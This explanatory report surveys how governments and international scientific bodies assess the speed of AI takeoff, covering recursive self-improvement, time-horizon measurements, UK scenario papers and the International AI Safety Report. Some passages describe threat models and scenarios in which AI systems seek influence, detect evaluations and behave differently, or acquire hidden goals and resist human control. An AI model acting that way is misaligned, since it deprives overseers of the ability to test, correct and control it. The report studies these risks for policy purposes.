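# How governments and international scientific bodies assess the speed of AI takeoff

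## What takeoff speed means and who assesses it

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI would go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would take months or a few years, while a slow one would take decades, giving laws, firms and safety methods time to adjust. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. For decades mostly philosophers, futurists and a few AI researchers discussed the argument. Since 2023 governments, legislatures and intergovernmental bodies have published or commissioned official assessments that bear on takeoff speed.

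Officials care about takeoff speed because their own work takes time. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in its *Technical primer* of November 2026 that AI could progress too fast for people to measure what systems can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. The Institute is a government body that tests frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Its warning reflects a worry about loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it.

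### Research automation and recursive self-improvement

Most arguments for a fast takeoff depend on AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do the work of developing AI, from assisting human researchers to fully replacing them. Some of this is already routine. According to the AI Security Institute, AI agents at the leading companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on an expert workshop held in July 2025, defines automation broadly, as any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development. Nobody disputes that automation in this sense exists, but there is disagreement about how far it will go and how it will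 affect the pace of AI development.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system builds a more capable successor with little or no human involvement, and the successor does the same. The Institute's primer uses the term in roughly this sense, but only for full automation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published twelve days before the primer, uses it for the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI, and treats "full" recursive self-improvement separately. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also adds "full" when it discusses systems that could build their own successors entirely.

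These usages differ enough that the same statement can be true in one sense and false in the other. "Recursive self-improvement has begun" is close to a truism in OpenAI's sense, but in the Institute's sense it means that the research division of an AI company no longer needs people. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, proposes separate names. In "weak recursion", a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when iron tools helped smiths make more iron. In "strong recursion", a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own, which the essay argues has never happened. The essay finds ample evidence of weak recursion at the AI companies and almost none of strong recursion.

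Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found the term used so inconsistently that they based their analysis in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* on "self-sustaining acceleration" instead. This is AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. They also distinguish between when AI could replace researchers at equal cost and when companies let it, since regulation or slow adoption could keep people in the job.

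An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Economists sometimes use a stricter definition. Cunningham and colleagues use the term to mean capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which is a property of an equation, not a forecast about any machine. Popular writing mixes these ideas together. The introduction to Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) describes a widespread belief in the AI world that self-improvement will bring a "fast takeoff" or "FOOM" and with it a technological singularity. Good made much the same inference in 1965. Full automation does not guarantee an explosion, because the remaining discoveries may get harder faster than the AI gets better at making them.

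### The feedback condition

In a simple model, the outcome depends on how much AI software improves as research accumulates. Let *S* be the quality of AI software and *E* the total research effort put into it so far, and suppose that *S* is proportional to *E* to the power *r*. Doubling the total effort then doubles the quality if *r* = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.6 if *r* = 0.7.

Suppose AI supplies the research effort in proportion to its own quality, *S*. To double *S*, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. But the AI is by then twice as good and supplies effort twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. The doublings get shorter if *r* is above 1 and longer if it is below 1, even though no human is slowing the research.

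Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

| | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Time to a 16-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | about 41 months |
| *r* = 0.7 | 12 months | 16.2 | 21.7 | 29.3 | about 79 months |

This is an illustration, and nobody knows the real value of *r*, but it shows how gradual the acceleration can be at first, which the word "explosion" hides. At *r* = 1.2 the loop is above the threshold, yet the second doubling takes only about forty days less than the first, a difference that an outside observer could easily miss. If the series continued forever, the doublings would take about 110 months in total, at which point quality would become infinite on paper. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept that recursive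 improvement could in principle produce it, but point out that in finite systems frictions usually slow growth long before the singularity, resulting in an S-shaped curve. They say the point at which this would happen in AI research is unknown.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) treat *r* as the returns to software research and ask whether it is above or below 1 in the real world. Cunningham and colleagues state the condition more generally, using elasticities (the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%). Progress sustains its own acceleration when algorithms that are 1% better raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, with outside inputs held fixed. This elasticity is the sum of two effects. The first is that past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find, and the second is that better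 algorithms make better AI researchers. In the small model above, the first effect is 1 − 1/*r* and the second is 1, so their sum exceeds 1 exactly when *r* does.

Historical evidence gives little reason to expect an explosion without AI systems contributing to research. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the measured figure is well below 1, and keeping progress steady has taken ever more researchers. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues make what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They find that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them suggest that the increase per point has been around 9% since coding agents arrived. Cunningham and colleagues therefore judged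 in September 2026 that the feedback loop was too weak to sustain the acceleration but was strengthening, and they do not rule out that it will soon be strong enough. Both judgments rely on self-reported speed-ups, which are weak evidence.

Scarce inputs would slow the loop further. The small model assumes that AI can do every part of the research. If AI writes excellent code but cannot judge which experiments are worth running, projects will have to wait for people who can. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas, to run the AI agents that generate them and to train the next model. Where good ideas cannot substitute for chips, even very capable AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for computing power. Data shortages could also slow training.

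Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold from the reproduction number used in the study of epidemics. Burtsev's number is the gain in research productivity that an improvement passes on to later development, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, improvements compound from one generation of systems to the next. More money, chips or staff can speed up progress without changing the number. In an example from Genewein and colleagues, hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending grows by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3, which together raise effective computing power more than tenfold a year. None of this requires the self-improvement loop to be above its threshold. In Burtsev's model, a loop can also cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible. Several companies that are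 each below the threshold could be above it together if improvements spread between them.

This distinction became the subject of a dispute in November 2026, when the non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) published a study of Anthropic based on access to the company's internal data. METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Critics quoted in *Iron Makes Iron* objected to the heavy redactions in the public version and noted that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster. METR was confident that larger training runs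 did not explain the result, but *Iron Makes Iron* argues that running AI agents also takes computing power, and that companies have expanded this supply enormously. If so, the doubled pace is good evidence that AI research is being automated but weak evidence that *r* exceeds 1, because that condition requires the other inputs to stay constant.

Experts at the workshop behind CSET's report disagreed about whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau because they held different assumptions about how AI research works. More data may not settle the disagreement, since each camp could interpret the same new figures as consistent with its own assumptions. CSET concluded that it may be hard either to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

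### Time horizons

METR also developed the time horizon, a measure that comes up throughout this subject. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the AI systems on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to how long the people took. The usual figure is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. A horizon of five hours means that the system has about even odds of completing a task of that length that resembles METR's. It does not mean that the system works for five hours, or that it can do any job that would take a person that long.

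METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, estimated time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the January estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

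METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long enough to separate the strongest systems. The Mythos figure is a lower bound, and it cannot show whether the trend steepened, held steady or flattened during 2026, which is a central question in assessing takeoff speed.

### Six kinds of official document

Most people who write official assessments do not work with unreleased AI systems. People at frontier AI companies who see those systems and the internal data know things that officials learn late or never. CSET found that public information on research automation depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. How officials use the evidence they have depends a good deal on who controls the text of the assessment.

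In a scientific synthesis, researchers review the published evidence and assess how strong it is. The International AI Safety Report is the main example. Governments nominate members of its advisory panel, who comment on drafts, but the independent experts who write the report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, decide its final content. People often compare it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but governments have more control over the IPCC's work because they approve its summaries for policymakers line by line.

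Civil servants or the staff of an international organisation write most scenario studies. A scenario describes a possible future, sometimes with a probability attached. The writers exercise judgement mainly in choosing which futures to include. A department can include a fast takeoff without claiming that one is likely, so it is a mistake to quote the scenario as a prediction.

The UK government's Frontier AI Trends Report draws on two years of testing by the AI Security Institute, which designs the tests and writes up the findings. The accompanying press release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that the report is not intended to make policy recommendations. These tests show only what a system could do when it was tested. Estimating takeoff speed from them requires extrapolation,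 which depends on some assumption about the feedback loop.

Intelligence estimates come from agencies that may hold secret information about foreign laboratories. Analysts from several agencies usually have to agree on a joint judgement, and officials then decide how much of it to publish. Outsiders see the conclusion and how confident the analysts are in it, but seldom the evidence.

Politicians decide what goes into a committee report. Members of a UK select committee take evidence, agree on a text and can vote on amendments to it, and the government then replies. In the US Congress, the majority party generally controls a committee's report, though the minority can attach its own views. Much of the material on takeoff in these reports is testimony, and a committee does not endorse a witness's forecast merely by publishing it.

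Diplomats negotiate the wording of declarations such as the one that 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Every signatory must accept every sentence, so a vague phrase may record a disagreement between governments and reveal little about the state of the evidence.

### What "likely" means

Some institutions use calibrated language, which means fixed words for probability or confidence with published definitions. US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, their UK counterparts use the "probability yardstick" of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, and the IPCC has its own guidance for authors. The three scales share a vocabulary but define it differently. The table gives the seven main steps of each scale; the IPCC also allows some finer ones.

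| US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
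| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% or more | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

Intelligence analysts in either country would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", but the IPCC would not. The easiest term to misread is "realistic possibility", which means a chance of nearly one in two on the UK yardstick but sounds like a polite way of saying that something cannot be dismissed.

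Probability is also separate from confidence. An analyst can call an outcome unlikely and have low confidence in that judgement because the sources are limited or experts disagree. Under Directive 203, analysts should not put a degree of likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two. The IPCC bases its confidence levels on the quality of the evidence and the degree of agreement about it. Most judgements about takeoff speed will probably carry low confidence, whatever probability they give, because the key quantity is unknown and specialists disagree about how to measure it.

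Many official statements about AI don't use a defined scale of likelihood. According to the Straits Times article *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the AI Security Institute told the prime minister in November 2026 that "we believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. No published table converts that phrase into a probability range.

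## The UK government's papers for the Bletchley summit, 2023

In late October 2023, a week before the first AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park, the UK government published three papers on the risks of AI. Two of them bear on takeoff speed. *Frontier AI* (2023) is a discussion paper on capabilities and risks. The Government Office for Science, which works for the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), which contains five scenarios for 2030. The third paper drew partly on intelligence assessments and looked only as far as 2025, according to the government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*.

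Neither the discussion paper nor the scenarios are government policy. In the chair's statement from the summit, the UK government called the discussion paper an initial step towards the shared evidence base that countries had promised in the Bletchley Declaration.

### What the discussion paper said about speed and control

The discussion paper has one short paragraph on AI speeding up AI development. The UK government wrote that researchers were already using frontier AI to create synthetic training data, write code and even improve model architectures, although people still did most AI research. It added that more automation could speed up progress significantly, bringing very capable systems sooner than expected and leaving less time to prepare. The paragraph does not estimate the size of this effect or discuss whether the acceleration would sustain itself. The paper briefly returns to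 the idea in a passage on market power, which says that a company with an early lead might extend it by using its own AI systems to do research faster.

The government was much more specific about the ordinary sources of progress. Over the previous decade the computing power used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million. Each year better algorithms had roughly halved the computing power needed, and training data had grown by more than 50%. The government thought a limit on one of these was unlikely to stop progress, because each could drive it independently, and it expected rapid improvement for several more years. That expectation therefore did not depend on AI doing the research. After 2030 developers would probably need new approaches, because a single training run would cost hundreds of billions of pounds and require more good data than the internet readily provides.

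The government cited surveys in which the median machine learning researcher gave human-level AI a greater than 10% chance of arriving by 2035. It also wrote that "many, if not most" other researchers did not expect AI to match people's general abilities within twenty years. These views can be compatible, since a researcher who gives human-level AI a 15% chance by 2035 may well not expect it by 2043. Much of the apparent disagreement could be about how to treat a modest probability.

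The discussion paper describes two ways people could lose control. In one, they hand over decisions bit by bit because AI is cheaper or better, until taking the decisions back is no longer practical. In the other, AI systems act to increase their own influence. They would need both a tendency to do this, which could come from a malicious user or from goals that developers never intended, and the ability to overcome countermeasures. The government saw early signs of relevant abilities in 2023, such as manipulation and hacking, but judged them too weak to pose significant risks. The AI agents of the time often got stuck in loops and could not correct themselves.

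Many experts considered loss of control very unlikely, and some thought the subject distracted from present harms. Others doubted that anyone could assess such hypothetical futures, and still others considered loss of control the default result of the path AI was on. The government did not choose between these views, but argued that the risks needed more research whatever their likelihood. The paper's eight outside reviewers included Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, though the paper does not represent their views.

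### How the Government Office for Science built its scenarios

The Office did its research between April and September 2023, and in the October paper it thanked more than 50 experts. Those named include seven people from Google DeepMind, including its chief executive Demis Hassabis, but only one each from OpenAI and Anthropic. Academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and the philosopher Shannon Vallor also contributed, as did officials from across government, including some from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

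The method appears in more detail in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the full edition, for which the number of experts had risen to more than 70. Staff and experts first listed 27 factors that were important and hard to predict, then grouped them into five "critical uncertainties":

- how capable AI systems become
- who owns them, who can use them and what limits their supply
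- how safe they are
- how widely people and businesses use them
- how far countries cooperate

Each of the five uncertainties became an axis with two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gives 32 combinations. The Office tested every outcome against every other and threw out combinations that made little sense, leaving 13. Experts then voted, and the Office kept five that it considered "sufficiently diverse and interesting".

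The vote therefore selected for variety, and the Office attached no probabilities to the five scenarios. It called a scenario plausible if the experts generally felt that it could happen. It left out new government policies so that departments could test their own, and it deliberately avoided any largely benign future. The scenarios are gloomy by design, so their tone is weak evidence of what the experts expected.

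On the capability axis, self-improvement rises and falls with general ability, which is a problem for anyone interested in takeoff. At the lower end, AI improves gradually, answers requests under human supervision and does not improve itself. At the upper end, an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, sets its own goals and improves itself. The axis has no natural place for AI that is excellent at AI research but unreliable elsewhere, or for an AGI that barely speeds up research because chips are scarce.

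### The five scenarios

The table combines the capability scores from the full edition, on a scale of 1 to 5, with the accounts in the October paper.

| Scenario | Capability score | Progress up to 2030 | Does AI improve AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | Steady, then a surprise leap in the late 2020s | Agents learn new skills, but do not take over AI research |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | Strong, mostly in specialised systems | Only through data: companies use what robots and vehicles record to refine them |
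| AI "Wild West" | 3 | Moderate, mostly in generating text, video and voices | No |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | Rapid from the mid-2020s, with a claim of AGI just before 2030 | Possibly, according to early tests |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | Slow, held back by errors and poor data | No |

In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers combine existing AI systems and software into agents that can plan, while the big companies struggle with a shortage of chips. Progress is sudden, but the scenario includes nothing that would make the next advance come faster.

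"Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" is the scenario closest to a takeoff. A large company launches a service that seems to qualify as AGI, with long-term memory and the ability to carry out complex plans with little or no supervision. Evaluators cannot tell whether it detects their tests and behaves differently as a result. They also worry that it could run its own training or improve its own code, and some researchers in the scenario fear that this would lead to the uncontrolled development of a superintelligence. The scenario ends there, so any takeoff would come after the period the Office covered.

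Outside the scenarios, the Government Office for Science reported that its experts' dates for the first AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. Several people at the leading companies thought some form of it was possible within five to ten years. The Office warned that many of those who predicted AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, and that independent experts generally could not examine the models. It also accepted that the companies might know more about their next generation of systems. Both points are fair, and together they make the companies' forecasts hard for officials to judge.

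The Office listed self-improvement among the capabilities that could make AI an existential threat, and warned that capabilities could outpace any safeguards if they developed quickly. It found "insufficient evidence to rule out" such a threat, but noted that many experts considered it very unlikely and saw few plausible routes to it. These findings are compatible because even a very unlikely threat is hard to rule out.

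### What the full edition added

The full edition is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025. The Government Office for Science had warned in the text that parts of it might soon be out of date, and by publication its main example of an autonomous agent, AutoGPT, was two years old. The five scenarios did not change. The main addition on takeoff was a direct discussion of an intelligence explosion. Some experts saw AI systems that edit their own code as a possible path to one, though the Office stressed that this was very uncertain.

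The Office also added "wildcards", radical events that departments could use to test their plans. In one, a system capable of recursive self-improvement sets off an intelligence explosion and becomes better than every human at every task. The Office described its wildcards as "possible, but not likely" by 2030. This was the closest it came to giving a probability for a fast takeoff, but the phrase is hard to interpret because "not likely" is not a step on the UK's probability yardstick and in ordinary English could mean anything from 1% to 40%.

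The experts also said that highly capable AI fitted best with tight control by big companies, weak safety and little international cooperation. Neither of the two high-capability scenarios has all three. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" assumes open access, and the "knife edge" scenario scores 4 out of 5 for safety. Because the Office selected scenarios for variety, it left out the version of rapid progress that its experts found most coherent.

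### The scenarios and the state of AI in late 2026

That combination appeared in June 2026, when the Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, a rewritten set of scenarios with a confusingly similar title. The Office used the same basic method but made job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty. It sorted the new scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. In the "Take-Off" scenario, automated AI research triggers "rapid recursive improvements", and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A US public-private partnership controls the best systems, China is close behind, and their race takes priority over safety. The leading system has acquired hidden goals in training and resists human control.

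The 2023 wildcard had become one of the five main scenarios, though the Office again declined to estimate likelihoods. More tellingly, AI now contributes substantially to AI research in all five new scenarios. Where progress slows, AI writes nearly all code and accelerates research without fully automating it. If progress continues, AI automates a large share of the research, but the returns diminish as computing power and good data run short. AI research becomes a runaway feedback loop only in the "Take-Off" scenario.

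The 2023 scenarios describe 2030, so nobody can yet judge their outcomes, but by late 2026 several of their assumptions about the path had proved wrong. The least accurate was "AI Disappoints", in which AI still struggles with multi-step tasks in 2030 and works under close supervision, while investors have moved on to fusion and quantum computing. According to the Government Office for Science, METR's time horizon for leading systems rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. The largest technology firms more than doubled their spending on equipment and buildings between 2023 and 2025. The time horizon covers a narrow range of tasks, but these figures are hard to reconcile with a stalled technology. Progress could still slow before 2030, but it would do so from a much higher level. In the 2026 scenarios, even the lowest capability score represents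 systems substantially better than those of 2026.

Progress in the "Wild West" scenario was also slower than what happened, although its market looks more familiar. In the scenario, authoritarian states released some of the most advanced models, and by 2026 China actually led in open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", shortages of data and data centres pushed the leading companies towards narrow systems. In reality, they kept building general systems, which came to handle text, images, audio and video together. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" correctly had agents as the next big change, but they came from open-source developers in the late 2020s. Agents actually arrived several years earlier, and the big companies built the strongest ones.

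Of the scenarios, "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" has proved the most accurate about the pace of AI progress. Capabilities improved rapidly in the mid-2020s, especially in planning and autonomous work. But they remained uneven, and the Government Office for Science still considers it uncertain whether systems will learn continuously after release by 2030.

The order of events in the scenario was also different, with a company building something like an AGI before anyone asked whether the system could improve itself. In reality, research automation was already well under way at the leading companies by late 2026, with people still in charge. The discussion paper's short paragraph on gradual automation was a better forecast of this than any of the five scenarios. A department that planned only with the 2023 scenarios might have waited for a company to announce AGI before worrying about AI improving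 AI.

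## The International AI Safety Report, 2024 to 2026

The countries that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023, along with the EU and the UN, agreed to support an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, has chaired it from the beginning. By February 2026 his team had published an interim report, two full reports and two shorter updates.

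In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, Bengio (2024) left open how fast AI would progress, because experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that progress up to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at current rates or "accelerate dramatically", for example if AI systems began to speed up AI research. The range is no narrower than in 2024, but the interim report's summary did not mention the automation of AI research, which the 2026 report uses as its example of how the fastest outcome could happen.

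### Who writes the report and who supports it

Bengio is ultimately responsible for the text, but he and the other writers decide on its content together. The early editions carry a disclaimer that the report does not represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor, or any government that supported it.

In 2024 the Expert Advisory Panel helped shape the report's scope and then commented on the full draft. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the shorter update of October 2025, described the panel's role as "technical feedback only". So a government that supports the report has nominated someone to comment on it, but has not agreed to its conclusions. Some nominees are officials, others are academics, and Japan's nominee for the first two editions worked for Sony.

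The UK government started the project and provides a secretariat at the AI Security Institute, which shares the work with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Bengio wrote in the interim report that the UK's agreement to the writers' complete independence was important to him.

| Edition | Occasion | Experts | Who nominated the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Seoul summit | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
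| First full report, January 2025 | Paris summit | 96 | The same 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
| Second full report, February 2026 | India summit | More than 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |

The United States dropped out of the panel before the 2026 report. Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce sat on the panel for the interim report and for the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and the October 2025 update still gave the number of countries as 30. The list in the 2026 report matches the one from January 2025 except that the United States is missing, and no explanation accompanies it. The team's usual description of the panel, with nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", is still true because it counts three organisations along with 29 countries, so a hurried reader would not notice the departure.

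China stayed on the report's panel, but the United States was absent. Its absence probably changed little in the text, because the panel only comments and researchers at American universities continued to write and advise. Companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed the 2026 draft. But the American absence does weaken the report's standing as a shared international assessment, because most frontier AI comes from the United States.

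The 2026 writers also had very different backgrounds on takeoff, and they and their senior advisers seem unlikely to have agreed on a single speed. The writers included Tom Davidson, who wrote with Eth on whether research automation would cause a software intelligence explosion, and Sayash Kapoor, who often writes with the sceptic Arvind Narayanan. The senior advisers included Narayanan, Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

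### The interim report, May 2024

Bengio reported in May 2024 that some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others considered extremely rapid progress possible or likely. Much of the disagreement was about whether developers could fix problems such as unreliability and factual errors by adding resources and refining existing methods, or would need new breakthroughs. Researchers also disagreed about whether the enormous growth in resources so far had produced any progress on basic challenges such as reasoning about cause and effect.

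The figures in the summary measure inputs. For the leading models, training compute was growing about fourfold a year, training data 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency 1.5- to 3-fold. If these trends continued, some models at the end of 2026 would train on 40 to 100 times as much compute as the largest models of 2023 and use it 3 to 20 times as efficiently, for a combined gain of 120 to 2,000 times. The experts disagreed about what models could do with these extra resources, and a more exact figure would not have settled that.

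The team wrote that data, chips, capital and local energy supply could hold the trends back, but their summary did not estimate when any of these would start to matter. They also did not consider how regulation might affect the speed of development, either then or in January 2025. The analysis therefore does not cover a slowdown that governments deliberately bring about.

The executive summary does not discuss AI doing AI research, although the UK government had given the idea a paragraph in its own discussion paper seven months earlier. The nearest passage is about autonomous AI systems that plan and pursue goals, which some experts feared could lead to a loss of control. There was not yet much to measure. The most capable models could write short programs, and METR's time horizon for leading systems was only about four minutes.

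### The first full report and o3, January 2025

In the first full report, Bengio kept the same range, writing that progress could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid", but changed the argument for it. Until then, companies had improved their models mostly by training them with more data and computing power. Now they could also use "inference scaling", in which a trained model uses more computing power on each problem, for instance to write out intermediate steps or improve its first solution. If this worked well enough, rapid progress would no longer depend only on ever larger training runs.

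The team also expected the largest training runs to use roughly 100 times as much computing power by the end of 2026 as in 2023, the top of the interim report's range, and extended the projection to 10,000 times as much by 2030. Recent research suggested that growth at this pace might remain physically feasible for at least several years. Experts disagreed as much about the consequences as about the speed. Some thought that risks such as loss of control were decades away, while others thought that AI could harm whole societies within a few years.

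The team stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out, OpenAI shared early test results for its new model o3, so Bengio added a note at the front. On several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, o3 had done much better than any earlier model, and on some it beat many human experts. Bengio singled out its result on a test of abstract reasoning, which he and many others had until recently thought out of reach.

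He took the results as evidence that "the pace of advances in AI capabilities may remain high or even accelerate". He added, in the report's opening pages, that researchers needed to better understand how developers' growing use of AI might affect the speed of AI development itself.

This was weak evidence for a change of tone. The results came from the company that built o3, the model was unreleased, and, as Bengio acknowledged, there was no public information about how it would perform on open-ended work. He left the main text unchanged and added footnotes to the key findings that referred readers to his note. The key findings of the January 2025 report therefore treat slow and extremely rapid progress evenly, while the Chair's note leans towards rapid progress. The note was the better guide to the following year, when companies widely adopted inference scaling and made their largest gains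 on the kinds of problems o3 was good at.

### The updates of late 2025

The report had needed a correction before it was even published, an early sign that an annual schedule would be too slow. In October 2025, Bengio introduced the first "Key Update" by explaining that AI was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication, with significant changes sometimes coming within weeks. The writers gave the same reason in an opinion piece, according to *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview published by the AI policy publication Transformer when the 2026 report came out.

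In the October update, Bengio and colleagues attributed most of the recent gains to what developers do after a model's initial training. Developers were using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to produce "reasoning models" that work through a problem step by step. Several of these models reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, solving five of the six problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best score rose from almost zero at the beginning of 2024 to about 40% late that year and over 60% by mid-2025. The time horizon at 50% success, which is how long people take to do tasks that models complete half the time, rose from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year.

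The time horizon was the most useful of these results for judging pace. A benchmark score cannot rise above 100%, so it is little help in predicting future progress once it gets close. A time horizon can keep rising as long as the testers have long enough tasks, and the team could extrapolate it.

They also collected a good deal of evidence that such tests overstate what the systems can do. In one study, the performance of reasoning models dropped by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. Some models had apparently memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified from their training data. AI agents did poorly in more realistic settings, completing fewer than 40% of the tasks in a customer service simulation and 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm. On open-ended web tasks such as planning trips, the best model succeeded only 12% of the time.

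The evidence on AI research automation was just as mixed. AI systems had begun to optimise algorithms, and the team thought progress in mathematics was worth watching, partly because mathematical skill helps with AI research. But researchers who evaluated one autonomous research system found shallow literature reviews, many failed experiments and some invented results. The team concluded that AI systems were useful research assistants but "not yet autonomous scientists".

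Two studies of programmers are relevant to the same question because much of AI research is writing and testing code. In large workplace experiments, developers with AI tools completed 26% more tasks. In a controlled study, AI tools made 16 experienced developers 19% slower when they worked on large codebases they knew well. Researchers at the leading AI companies probably resemble the second group more than the first. If so, there was little reason in 2025 to think that AI was speeding up their work much, though 16 people is a very small sample and the tools were improving quickly.

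The October update does not forecast the pace of AI progress to 2030. A second update, published in November under the same title, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), covered safeguards and risk management.

### The second full report, February 2026

The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues made its possible futures more specific by drawing on new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies and runs expert forecasts. They adopted four OECD scenarios for AI progress by 2030, from a stall to a sharp acceleration, and called all of them plausible. They found little agreement among experts about which was most likely.

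In 2024, the range described what different experts believed. The 2026 report gave its own range of what could happen by a stated date, with reasons for each outcome. It also observed that events since January 2025 had mostly matched the rapid trajectories in the previous report, but it kept the slow end of the range because the trends could still run into limits.

#### What could slow progress down

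The team examined these limits in much more detail than the summary of the interim report had.

| Possible limit | Evidence | The team's judgement up to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | The largest training runs would need 4–16 gigawatts in 2030; the US is building enough for runs of about 10 gigawatts | Will probably not prevent further growth in computing power |
| Chips | Chip production could support training runs 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's; current growth requires 10,000 times | Significant, but unlikely to prevent growth at current rates if investment continues |
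| Data | There are about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of high-quality public text, and some training sets already approach this | Images, video and AI-generated data may help, but researchers need new techniques to make good use of them |
| Money | A frontier training run costs about $500 million in computing power; the next generation may cost $1–10 billion | Unknown, and a major reason why the future of capabilities is uncertain |

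The report's executive summary gave data and energy as examples of bottlenecks that might cause a plateau, but its detailed analysis suggests that money is the more serious constraint. Training runs will keep growing only while investors expect a return, and many businesses were still struggling to make good use of AI. OpenAI had discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model improved about as much as its size predicted, which suggests that a bigger model can be better without being worth its cost.

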